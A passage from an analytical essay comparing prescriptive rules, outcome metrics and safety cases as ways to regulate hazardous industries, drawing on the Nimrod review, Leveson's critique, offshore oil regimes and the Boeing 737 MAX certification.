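| Nobody tests the substance | Audits of process only | Aiming to produce a document; too few people with the skill to challenge |

In Kelly's "apologetic" safety case, the authors admit that something does not work as intended and then explain why that is acceptable. The explanation may be right, and ALARP allows an operator to leave a risk alone if reducing it would cost far too much. The danger is that the authors already know a redesign would be expensive when they start to explain. In the "approximation to the truth", a tidy diagram includes the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, and the reader must check the hazard log to learn that the matter is less simple. The Nimrod safety case would fit that description well.

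Adding pages to a safety case reduces the attention a reviewer can give each one. A reviewer with 40 hours to read 400 pages has six minutes a page. If the operator adds 400 pages of accurate but minor detail, that falls to three minutes, even for the pages that matter most. Haddon-Cave thought that some of the length in military cases was there to justify the consultants' invoices and to give the report a "thud factor". He had also seen argument diagrams yards long. But length alone is a poor guide to a bad case, because much of an offshore case consists of technical appendices that an inspector may need.

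Britain's civil nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, also recognises the problem. Its guide for inspectors has an appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps. The country's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, complained in 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too complex and put process ahead of safe outcomes. Requiring operators to write more may make gaming easier, because they can hide weaknesses in the extra paperwork.

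Outsourcing a safety case excludes the people who could have supplied the missing fact. None of the engineers or aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave heard of military safety cases written by consultants who had never visited the type of aircraft they were describing, and of some prepared by secretaries. In the fuel-line example, consultants could have all the maintenance records and still not know how crews refill the tank.

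Haddon-Cave pointed out that Cullen had met the same faults years before, when he also led the inquiry into the 1999 collision of two trains at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. By then the railways had safety cases of their own. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Cullen that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". Another witness, a former inspector, said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen thought safety cases tended to become bureaucratic and did not want to make this worse, so he suggested that they could refer to the details instead of including them all.

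The pattern can occur in a much smaller business. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with the food hygiene plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of disease. The plan contained untrue statements, claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed and did not cover bought-in products, which turned out to be the source of the trouble. The inspectors missed all this. A small butcher has no consultants to blame, and an inspector could have tested the cooling claim with a thermometer.

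### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the safety of engineered systems, thinks the trouble starts with the task that safety case writers are given. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument that a system is safe. She objects that people who set out to prove this will look for evidence that supports it and interpret doubtful evidence the same way, which psychologists call confirmation bias. They can nearly always find such an argument, whether or not the system is safe.

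Suppose two engineers are equally honest and skilled, but one has to show that a fire at the hot pipe is unlikely and the other has to find as many ways as possible for a fire to start. The first will probably collect leak records, as in the claim tree, and may stop when the number falls below the objective. The second has a reason to go and watch the crew refill the tank.

The same engineers could also write a prescriptive rule that misses the overflow. Leveson's answer concerns the people who must follow the rule. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that following a required process is not open to confirmation bias, because nobody selects what to tell the regulator or leaves out negative evidence. An operator that must measure a gap of 50 mm does have little to select. But selection returns when the rule depends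 on a test. When fire barriers for American nuclear plants were tested, somebody chose how to install the Thermo-Lag samples and which temperature criterion to use.

Wilkinson similarly replied that prescriptive rules also contain a claim of safety, since the regulator is in effect promising that those who follow them will be safe. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another participant on the same mailing list reported that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in civil aircraft certification and in safety case proceedings, and that he had seen no systematic bias. That is one practitioner's impression, and comparing the two settings would not easily reveal a bias that affected both.

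In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reported research which found that it was extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Defenders of safety cases have proposed three ways to limit the damage from this bias.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the safety case a "Risk Case", so that its authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the cases themselves, with front-line staff in a major role, and to keep them short. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator he had helped to create, still uses "Safety Case" in its manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, although the manual has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod Review and on Kelly. The new name would probably not have made much difference. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper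 safety'* defines a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and its author would still be looking for confirmation.

John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, had proposed a more substantial change, which Haddon-Cave supported. Safety case writers would argue that the operator has controlled the risks, and would list the areas where it has not yet done so. A claim that a system is safe leaves no natural place for such a list. The UK Ministry of Defence's current procedure covers what to do if the writers conclude that a system is not safe enough, so they are at least officially allowed to reach that conclusion.

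A second proposal is to record the counter-arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want safety case authors to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to write down each one with how they resolved it. Reviewers can then see which doubts the authors considered. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain. In the claim tree, someone would have to write under Claim 1, "Fuel could reach the pipe some other way", and the authors would need to answer it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, similarly wants authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe as they write the case. He thinks the remedy lies in this process and sees little need for new notations or tools.

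An operator can game defeaters too, by recording many that are easy to dismiss. A reviewer might learn more by asking which defeaters led the operator to change the machine. If none of several hundred did, either the design was excellent or the people who wrote the safety case did not look hard for flaws.

The third proposal is to have someone else challenge the case. Wilkinson accepted Leveson's point about bias and said it was why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator, a subject he thought she had neglected. This seems the strongest of the replies because it does not depend on the authors' state of mind, though it does require a reviewer with the time, skill and willingness to reject the case. QinetiQ was nominally the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, and its signature made the case look more reliable than it would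 have with no adviser.

### Second and third tries

A regulator that rejects a safety case will normally let the operator submit another one. Suppose that a reviewer catches a bad argument 90 per cent of the time. The argument then has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the operator submits three times and each review is independent of the others, the chance that the reviewer catches it every time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. So the operator has a 27 per cent chance of getting a bad argument accepted. In ten tries, the chance is 65 per cent. In general, for a reviewer who catches a fraction *c* of bad arguments:

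chance of passing within *n* tries = 1 − *c*^*n*

Repeated tries also raise the dangerous share of passes. In the invented example of 100 installations with a strong check, 2 of the 20 dangerous installations and 72 of the 80 safe ones pass. If every operator can try three times, about 5 dangerous installations and nearly all 80 safe ones will pass. The dangerous share rises from under 3 per cent to about 6 per cent, although the extra tries also let through nearly all of the 8 safe installations that the regulator had wrongly refused. To keep the chance of a bad argument passing at 10 per cent over three tries, the reviewer would have to catch about 96.5 per cent of bad arguments on each try.

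Real tries are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. A reviewer who found the overflow last time will look for it again, so submitting the same case unchanged would be pointless. If the 10 per cent of cases that pass all contain a kind of flaw that nobody at the regulator recognises, they will pass at the first try and the other 90 per cent never will, so the chance after three tries is still 10 per cent. Better review of the usual kind would not catch those flaws, though a reviewer from a different background might.

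Resubmission can also succeed much more often than the formula predicts, because the operator learns from each rejection what the reviewer looks at. If the operator then rewrites the argument without changing the plant, the reviewer's chance of catching the problem might fall from 90 per cent to 70 and then to 50. The chance of passing within three tries would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 69 per cent. Reviewers may also get tired, or come under pressure because an expensive platform is standing idle. But many operators respond to a rejection by fixing the problem. The second submission should therefore state what has changed in the plant as well as in the text.

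An operator can commission four analyses of the fire risk and submit only the most reassuring one, so the reviewer never sees the other three. This is expensive to do with an oil platform, but an AI developer writing a safety case can often repeat a test cheaply. A regulator could require operators to list every analysis they commissioned, though it would need some way to find the ones they left out.

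Repeated review after acceptance, like the five-yearly review of British offshore cases, helps the regulator. If a fresh reviewer had a 90 per cent chance of catching a bad argument each time, only 1 in 100 bad arguments would survive both the original review and the first five-yearly one. Here too, it is doubtful that the reviews are independent. The Hemyc fire barrier kept its approval for over 20 years partly because the industry could cite the first approval as a reason not to look again.

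### Whether safety cases work

Leveson's paper claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support the claim. But the HSE figures he cited start only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show whether it improved on what came before. The absence of a second Piper Alpha in Britain doesn't settle the question either, just as 30 years of successful flying did not show that the Nimrod was safe.

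Both agreed that rigorous studies are scarce. Wilkinson thought a literature review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for HSE in 2003 deserved more attention. Vectra found good support for the claim that the safety case regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing the case. The evidence on safety culture was mixed but positive on the whole, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings fit the National Academies' suggestion that a new duty makes managers think about neglected problems, but they are less informative about the fifth edition of a case than about the first.

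A study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, published by NASA in 2017, collected seven claims that people make for assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases. These include claims that the cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods, organise information better, allocate responsibility more clearly and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the study the main work on the subject. However, its results come entirely from published literature, which contained very little systematic research, and from interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience. Accounts of big projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel, were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Sujan (2016), who reviewed practice in six British industries, had also noted the lack of evaluation.

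Habli and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to understate it. They do not infer that safety cases are useless, because the effect of most safety activities is very hard to measure. They think safety cases should be compared with other ways to spend the same money and effort, such as detailed standards written for one industry. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe.

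Habli and colleagues also proposed that researchers write down rival accounts of how a safety case changes what engineers do, including negative ones, and then look for evidence that separates them. For example, a clearer and more rigorous argument about aircraft software might make almost no difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, which engineers understand well, but reduce incidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. That finding would support writing full arguments for new technology and using detailed standards for familiar equipment. They had not run the study, which they expected to be expensive, and were unsure whether industry would pay for it.

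## What each form asks the regulator to know

Wilkinson's defence of safety cases depended on a regulator that challenges them rigorously. The regulator's staff can do this only if they know nearly as much about a plant as the people who wrote its safety case. Prescriptive rules and outcome metrics also require expertise, but at different times.

A regulator needs experts to write a prescriptive rule. The National Academies point out that a regulator can prescribe an action with confidence only if it understands the hazard, the remedy and how firms operate. Once the rule exists, people with much less training can enforce it. To choose an outcome metric, a regulator has to know how the thing it measures leads to a disaster. Limiting equipment noise, for example, would do little to prevent industrial fires. The regulator later needs people who can audit the data. Under safety cases, the regulator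 needs experts for every submission.

The timing has a large effect on cost. Suppose that writing the rule about fuel lines and hot pipes takes five years of expert time, and that an ordinary inspector then spends half a day a year at each of 100 installations. Suppose also that an expert needs 400 hours to review one safety case thoroughly. If an expert works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing 100 cases takes 25 years of expert time, so a regulator that reviews each case every five years has to employ five experts permanently. With 1,000 installations it would need 50, while the rule would still take five years of expert time to write.

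The rule's advantage shrinks as the rule ages, because somebody has to notice when it is out of date. A regulator that let its tsunami experts go after licensing a plant would have nobody to judge a new estimate of the wave height. It would also struggle with Carla's request to keep her double pipe instead of a 50 mm gap, since assessing an equivalent measure takes much the same knowledge as assessing a small safety case.

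### One submission under each form

An inspector enforcing the fuel-line rule works out which lines and pipes it covers, then measures the gap at its narrowest point and the temperature of the pipe with the machine running at full load. The inspector then compares the seals on a few joints with the maintenance log. A weak inspector measures wherever the tape reaches easily and trusts the log, and so misses a bad gap or a forged entry. Even a good one may miss the vibration cracks, because the rule doesn't mention them. Most of the expertise goes into writing the rule, and a mistake in it affects every machine, so a weak rule-writer does more harm than a weak inspector.

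Under the outcome metric, the operator submits a number, say 4 leaks in 500,000 hours, or 0.8 per 100,000. The assessor first has to find out what the operator counts as a leak, who records leaks, and whether the hours come from a meter. The assessor then looks for records that should agree with the count, such as orders for new seals, cleaning logs, and the difference between the fuel bought and the fuel burned. A weak assessor who checks only the division and the signature would miss leaks that staff classified as seeps and joints that the operator moved to a contractor's pump. The National Academies expect that offshore, where installations are remote, monitoring releases will be harder than spot-checking equipment.

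The knowledge needed to choose a good measure may not exist yet. The US offshore regulator enlisted the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to run a confidential system for reporting near misses. The National Academies thought that analysing such reports might reveal events linked closely enough to disasters for a regulator to set limits on those events.

Reviewing the safety case from the previous section takes more steps:

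1. Visit the machine and check that people use it as the case describes.
2. Write a list of ways a fire could start, before reading the authors' list.
3. Follow each claim back to the original records, and ask who chose the 40 machines with maintenance data.
4. Find the assumptions that connect the claims, and redo the arithmetic without them. If leaks were ten times as common on machines with gaps in the insulation, the yearly chance of a fire would be 1 in 2,000, five times the objective.
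5. Put the differences to the operator, then accept the case, reject it or attach conditions.

Weak reviewers tend to check only what they can check from the document, such as whether every claim has evidence and whether the numbers multiply correctly. They skip the visit and the independent list, which are the steps most likely to expose the overflowing tank. A reviewer needs enough expertise to have written the safety case in order to write that list.

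Weak review of safety cases can reverse the ranking of the forms. Among the 100 invented installations, 10 per cent of those that passed a checklist were dangerous, compared with under 3 per cent of those that passed a strong check. Suppose a weak reviewer catches only 6 of the 12 installations with a familiar hazard, because a fluent author can explain it away, and 1 of the 8 with some other danger. Then 13 dangerous installations pass along with the 72 safe ones, so about 15 per cent of those that pass are dangerous. With reviewers like these, the regulator would do better to keep the checklist.

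### Inspectors and reviewers

In 2010, before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Minerals Management Service had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 55. In 2018 its successor had 125, or about one for every 16. These inspectors worked from checklists. To review a safety case for each of 2,000 facilities every five years, at 400 hours a case, the successor would have had to hire about 100 expert reviewers, nearly as many as it had inspectors. That estimate is too high, since many American platforms are small and simple.

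Britain's HSE and Norway's offshore regulator together oversee fewer than 500 facilities with relatively large staffs. Both obtained budget commitments to hire people with experience of the industry and of risk analysis. When HSE's staff visit a platform, they spend days talking to workers and managers and watching how they work, without a checklist. Norway's regulator sends teams from several disciplines to operators' onshore control rooms.

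Other regulators have imposed management duties without enough staff to oversee them. Canada's energy regulator told the National Academies that auditing one operator's management systems can take nearly a year. The US pipeline regulator has trouble hiring and keeping qualified people, partly because companies pay more. When the agency first required integrity management programmes, it expected expertise in risk modelling to spread quickly through the industry. It spread more slowly, so the agency had to develop its own.

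Nuclear regulators have specialists, but the number of inspectors per reactor doesn't show whether they examine the right evidence and follow it up. The engineer who found the Hemyc test reports unconvincing in 2005 could have reached that view years earlier if anyone had asked for the reports. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors recorded signs of the leak but didn't follow them up.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

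Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. When the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, almost nobody at the agency understood what that software could do.

The MAX had new engines, and Boeing found that the aircraft might not meet the FAA's handling requirements in some high-speed turns. Engineers therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

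After the crashes the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine the approval. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after finding in flight tests that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at those speeds. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the software had to move it further. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, said MCAS had changed from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

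Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension. Many of the documents it gave the FAA were revised from those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the analysis were in Boeing's internal papers.

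To decide whether a false activation of MCAS would be dangerous, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow the same time, about one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. If the pilot took eight seconds, the stabiliser would move more than 2 degrees.

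The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. NASA researchers had since found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, but an airline crew has to identify it, perhaps with several alarms sounding. The calculation also treated the fault as a single event. FAA (2021), the agency's review of the aircraft's return to service, begins its conclusions with two safety issues, that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could reset and command the nose down again.

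An assessor needed to be equally well informed to judge Boeing's probability calculation. A failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous" could have a chance of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, so a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 was low enough. The multiplication was correct, but the reviewers thought that the 1-in-1,000 figure existed to help engineers choose flight tests, and that using it here was not standard practice.

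The hazard rating also decided which other requirements applied. The rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe offers little protection if the manufacturer has rated the fault's result as less than catastrophic. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing gave MCAS a less critical rating, which let the company avoid more complex assessments. So a prescriptive rule that is hard to game depended on a judgement in the firm's own argument.

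Regulators around the world commonly let a firm's own staff carry out checks on their behalf. This practice, called delegation, gives them access to more experts. On the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated to Boeing the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans. By 2016 the share had reached 87 per cent, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

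About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. Some were new to the work. They had to approve the documents that the FAA had retained and audit the ones it had delegated. The reviewers concluded that the shortage may have left too few FAA specialists involved.

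Boeing's delegates had the knowledge, but they were not well placed to pass it on. They had to try to resolve difficult questions inside Boeing's organisation first, and had to file a summary of any technical conversation they had with the FAA. The reviewers also found signs of "undue pressure" on these engineers.

Parts of the FAA knew about MCAS. The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline of the approval (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to press accounts of the timeline, FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had increased the software's range, but certification engineers did not, and neither did the FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) blames Boeing's failure to submit documents about the change, but the FAA also had no reliable way to combine what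 its own offices knew.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled with it until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The next day, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with another crew, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for a runaway stabiliser but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, and 157 people died.

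The 737 MAX is often cited as proof that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be deadly. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this view in the *Final Committee Report*, while noting that Boeing and the FAA had suggested the aircraft was compliant. The international reviewers were less sure. They agreed that the FAA had followed its procedure for modified aircraft, but asked it to check again whether the 737 MAX met several specific requirements.

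They thought the extent of delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved, and that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement benefits from hindsight but is well supported, since a specialist who knew the software's inputs and limits would have had obvious questions about the single sensor. Other authorities have published criteria for what a manufacturer must show them directly, usually based on how critical or novel the item is. MCAS would have qualified as novel, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not anticipated.

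### Delegation since the crashes

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at a manufacturer, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law also restricts the FAA from delegating the review of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

In an audit the following year, the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's delegates were still not independent enough. The audit also found that FAA engineers still struggled to combine certification with oversight. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations and set target dates through the end of 2025.

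Two remained open in June 2026. One calls for the FAA to update its rule on modified aircraft to cover new technology in old designs. The other calls for formal procedures, including written records of approvals, in the group that evaluates how crews will operate an aircraft. Both bear directly on MCAS. The FAA may be slow to change the rule on modified aircraft because it has aligned that rule with those of other countries, but it needs no foreign agreement to keep written records of approvals.

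After the 2019 crash, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that clears each newly built 737 MAX to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume this in alternate weeks. The certificate confirms that an aircraft matches the approved design, so this check would not have caught the fault in MCAS. Any change in how well the FAA understands new designs would show in its next approval of a novel system, but it would be much harder to observe than a change in who signs certificates.

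### Borrowed expertise and capture

Regulators without enough experts can also rely on experts from outside the firm. US offshore operators must hire outside auditors to check each management programme within two years and then every three years. The regulator does not have to recruit its own auditors, but it still has to judge the outside auditors and the bodies that accredit them. Because the operator hires the auditor, an auditor known to be strict may not get the next contract.

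France uses a similar arrangement for hazardous industrial plants. Inspectors who doubt a safety case can demand a third-party review, but the company that owns the plant chooses and pays the reviewer. Consultants write most of the safety cases, so a consultancy could end up reviewing a rival's work for a company it hopes to have as a client. The regulator could choose the reviewer itself and charge the company, but it would still be choosing from the same small group of firms. A paid reviewer may also fail to do the work, as when QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it.

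Regulators can also gain expertise by recruiting from industry, and for offshore safety cases they almost have to, because few other people know how a platform works. Reviewers also leave for industry, because companies pay more. Their detailed knowledge of what the regulator looks for can help a new employer build a safer plant or write a more persuasive case. A reviewer who hopes to make that move may hesitate to reject a case from a likely employer.

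Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery if an agency relies on a firm first for facts, then for advice on which facts matter, and finally for the view that there is no problem. This partly happened to the FAA with Boeing's MCAS software. Boeing held the technical details and decided which changes to point out. It also left MCAS off the list of systems that had to meet a rule on equipment used by the crew, so nobody assessed the software against that rule.

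The House committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to capture. The international reviewers found that the FAA had too few experienced engineers, which could explain much of the same behaviour, because an overworked office will also accept what it is told. Later evidence points more clearly to capture. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could return to service. The committee's investigation began with whistleblowers, who may not have seen everything. But the FAA had strong reason to pay attention to these tests, because there had been two crashes and the earlier assumption about pilots' reactions had proved wrong.

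Industry can also capture rule-making, through the standards its committees write. In the United States, though, an agency has to publish a proposed rule and respond to comments, so outsiders can read it and object. Much of the discussion of a safety case is between the operator and the regulator. British and Norwegian officials told a National Academies committee that their system depends on close cooperation among regulators, companies and workers. The National Academies committee warned that this could conflict with American norms, which limit an agency's contact with some interested parties when the others are not included.

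### Learning by reviewing

Defenders of safety cases can argue that regulators gain the expertise they need by reviewing them, and so should not wait until they are expert to start. A reviewer who has questioned companies about 50 safety cases has seen how different companies handle the same hazard, which no single operator can see. An inspector who ticks the same items for ten years may learn little. HSE and its Norwegian counterpart say that their close work with operators gives them valuable insight into the risks of particular installations.

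The US pipeline regulator's experience gives this some support. It developed its own skill in risk modelling only after it had told companies to manage their risks, and it later worked with small operators on software to help them write their plans. However, some operators performed poorly while the regulator was still learning. The testimony from the North Sea is plausible, but it comes from agencies describing their own method, and nobody has compared what their staff know with what the staff of a rule-based regulator know.

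What a regulator learns from a review also depends on who does it. When the FAA delegated the MCAS documents, Boeing's engineers gained the experience of assessing them instead of the FAA's. A regulator that pays consultants to review its safety cases likewise trains the consultants, and after several years it may be less able to check their work than when it started.

Reviewers who learn mainly from operators' documents may learn to overlook what the operators overlook. If every company's safety case treats a four-second reaction as normal, a reviewer who reads 50 of them will probably come to think so too. The independent hazard list and the visit to the machine give the reviewer another source of knowledge, but both take time, and reviewers with a backlog tend to skip them. A new regulator, including any that governments set up for AI, would need experienced reviewers before the first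 safety cases arrived, and enough of them to keep up with submissions while they learned.

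## Arguments and evidence on which form resists gaming best

Each of the three forms has defenders who think it is the hardest to game. Their arguments depend on where most of the danger lies and how good the people checking are. Several decades of experience with real regimes have helped test some of these premises, but much less than one might hope.

### The argument for prescriptive rules

The argument for prescriptive rules has three premises. Inspectors can quickly see whether an operator has complied, they can therefore check often, and an operator that complies has lowered its risk. If all three hold, no operator can keep passing inspections while its plant stays dangerous.

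A clear rule increases the number of people who could expose cheating, because the crew can see a 50 mm gap or a missing valve as well as an inspector can. A union official from the petrochemical industry told the National Academies committee that workers can understand detailed rules. When Britain and Norway moved to goal-setting regulation, offshore workers worried that operators would write risk plans that workers could not evaluate. But some requirements can't be checked by looking, as the fire barriers showed.

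Frequent inspections catch operators that let equipment on the inspection checklist decay. American inspectors visit every offshore production platform at least once a year, sometimes unannounced, so operators can't always prepare. But a visit usually lasts only a few hours and follows a standard checklist, so repeated visits may reveal little more than a single visit about hazards that aren't on it.

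The premise that compliance lowers risk is the weakest, because it holds only for hazards that the people who wrote the rule understood. In the invented example, most of the dangerous installations with unlisted hazards passed.

### The argument for outcome metrics

Supporters of outcome metrics can reply that rules fail because they regulate the wrong thing. A metric measures the harm itself, so an operator can improve its figure only by reducing harm. A number also leaves the operator little room to persuade the regulator, who doesn't need to understand the plant's design.

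Major accidents are too rare to serve as a useful outcome metric. Counts of more frequent events, such as injuries, can look good while the risk of a major accident stays high, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon. Choosing a better measure, such as gas leaks, requires the knowledge of the plant that the metric was supposed to make unnecessary.

Incident counts also depend on how people define and report events. The US offshore regulator changed its incident reporting rules in July 2006, and its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), cautioned in *Loss of Well Control* (2012) that the change might have affected the 2006 count of wells out of control. An operator that classifies a leak as a "seep" also changes the count, but for its own benefit.

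The argument works better for a physical quantity that an inspector can measure at any time. The National Academies describe a formula in US pipeline rules that sets the maximum safe operating pressure of a pipe. The designer can choose the steel, wall thickness and fabrication method, as long as the pressure stays within the limit. The limit is hard to game because excess pressure can itself split a pipe, and a gauge can show it before anything breaks. However, the limit covers only one cause of failure and doesn't stop an excavator from hitting the pipe.

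### The argument for safety cases

One argument for safety cases is that the operator has to show that its plant is safe, whereas under a prescriptive rule the regulator has to show that the operator broke it. Any doubt about safety should therefore count against the operator. The operator must also look for hazards itself, and can't excuse missing one by saying that no rule mentioned it. Finally, the operator has to do what its safety case says it will do. In Britain, for example, an offshore operator breaches the regulations if it does not carry out the arrangements in its accepted safety case.

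In practice, how much an operator must prove depends on the regulator. According to the National Academies, officials at Britain's HSE typically challenge a decision in a safety case by asking for more details and justification, and they are required by law to help operators improve their cases. An operator can respond by making the platform safer or by improving only the document. After acceptance, the burden of proof can also shift back to the regulator, as it did when the nuclear industry defended the Hemyc fire barrier by citing its approval.

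An operator that must write a safety case can't excuse itself by saying that no rule covered a hazard, but it can still fail to look for the hazard or leave it out of the case. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because British offshore safety cases are not public. The National Academies committee could not read one that HSE had accepted, whereas anyone can read an American drilling rule.

An operator's promises bind it only if somebody checks that it keeps them. Norway's auditor general found that the country's offshore regulator had often accepted operators' word, as described below.

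### When a checklist beats a reviewer

The invented installations can show what would decide between a prescriptive rule and a safety case. Let *u* be the share of dangerous installations whose hazard is not on the checklist. Inspectors miss 1 in 12 of the listed hazards, and 90 per cent of the installations with unlisted hazards pass. The share of dangerous installations that pass is then:

(1 − *u*)/12 + 0.9*u*

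A strong reviewer of safety cases lets through 10 per cent of dangerous installations, whatever the hazard. The checklist lets through fewer only if *u*, the share of dangerous installations whose hazard is not on the list, is below about 2 per cent. A weak reviewer, who misses half of the listed hazards and seven-eighths of the others, lets through a share of (1 − *u*)/2 + 0.875*u*. The checklist lets through fewer than this reviewer unless *u* is above about 94 per cent.

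The share of unlisted hazards in a real industry is probably well inside that range. If so, the choice between the two forms depends more on the quality of the reviewers than on the mix of hazards. The exact limits of the range depend on invented figures, but the conclusion would hold as long as good and bad reviewers differ this much.

### Accident rates in Britain, Norway and the United States

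Offshore oil offers the best chance to compare the forms, because Britain, Norway and the United States regulate the same activity with different emphases. A National Academies committee studied these three regimes and the pipeline regimes of the United States and Canada, which differ less from each other because both combine detailed rules with management duties. The committee stated that it did not intend to assess which of the five worked better.

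The table below uses the committee's figures for deaths and injuries. The rates for loss of well control (an uncontrolled flow of oil, gas or other fluid) come from *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators for Alaska OCS* (2014), a report for the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases US waters to oil companies.

| Measure | United States | Britain or North Sea | Problem with the comparison |
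|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | Nearly 4 (2009–2016) | Britain: 0.7 (2007–2015) | Only the US figure includes helicopter crashes |
| Injuries per year | 241 (2009–2016) | Britain: 40 (2007–2015) | The British figure covers only severe injuries |
| Losses of well control per 1,000 wells drilled | Gulf of Mexico: 3.45 | North Sea: 2.99 | One rate covers the whole North Sea |
| Losses of well control per 1,000 well-years of production | Gulf of Mexico: 0.106 | North Sea: 0.051 | The North Sea had only about 3 events |

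Britain appears to have less than a fifth as many deaths as the United States, but neither average allows for the number of workers. Adding just one helicopter crash, which killed 16 people off Scotland in April 2009, would raise the British average from 0.7 to about 2.5. The Deepwater Horizon accounts for about a third of the American deaths. A single accident can therefore change the ranking or account for most of the gap.

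For drilling, the rates imply about 109 losses of well control in the Gulf and 41 in the North Sea. The North Sea would have had about 47 at the Gulf's rate, and a difference of 6 could easily be chance. For wells in production, the North Sea's rate is half the Gulf's, but the North Sea had only 3 events and would have had about 6 at the Gulf's rate. Even if the underlying rates were the same, the North Sea would have 3 or fewer events about 13 per cent of the time.

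The regions' ranking also depends on which events matter most. Half of the North Sea events ended within 3 minutes, compared with 200 minutes in the Gulf. But it took 20 days for 90 per cent of the North Sea events to end, compared with 8 days in the Gulf.

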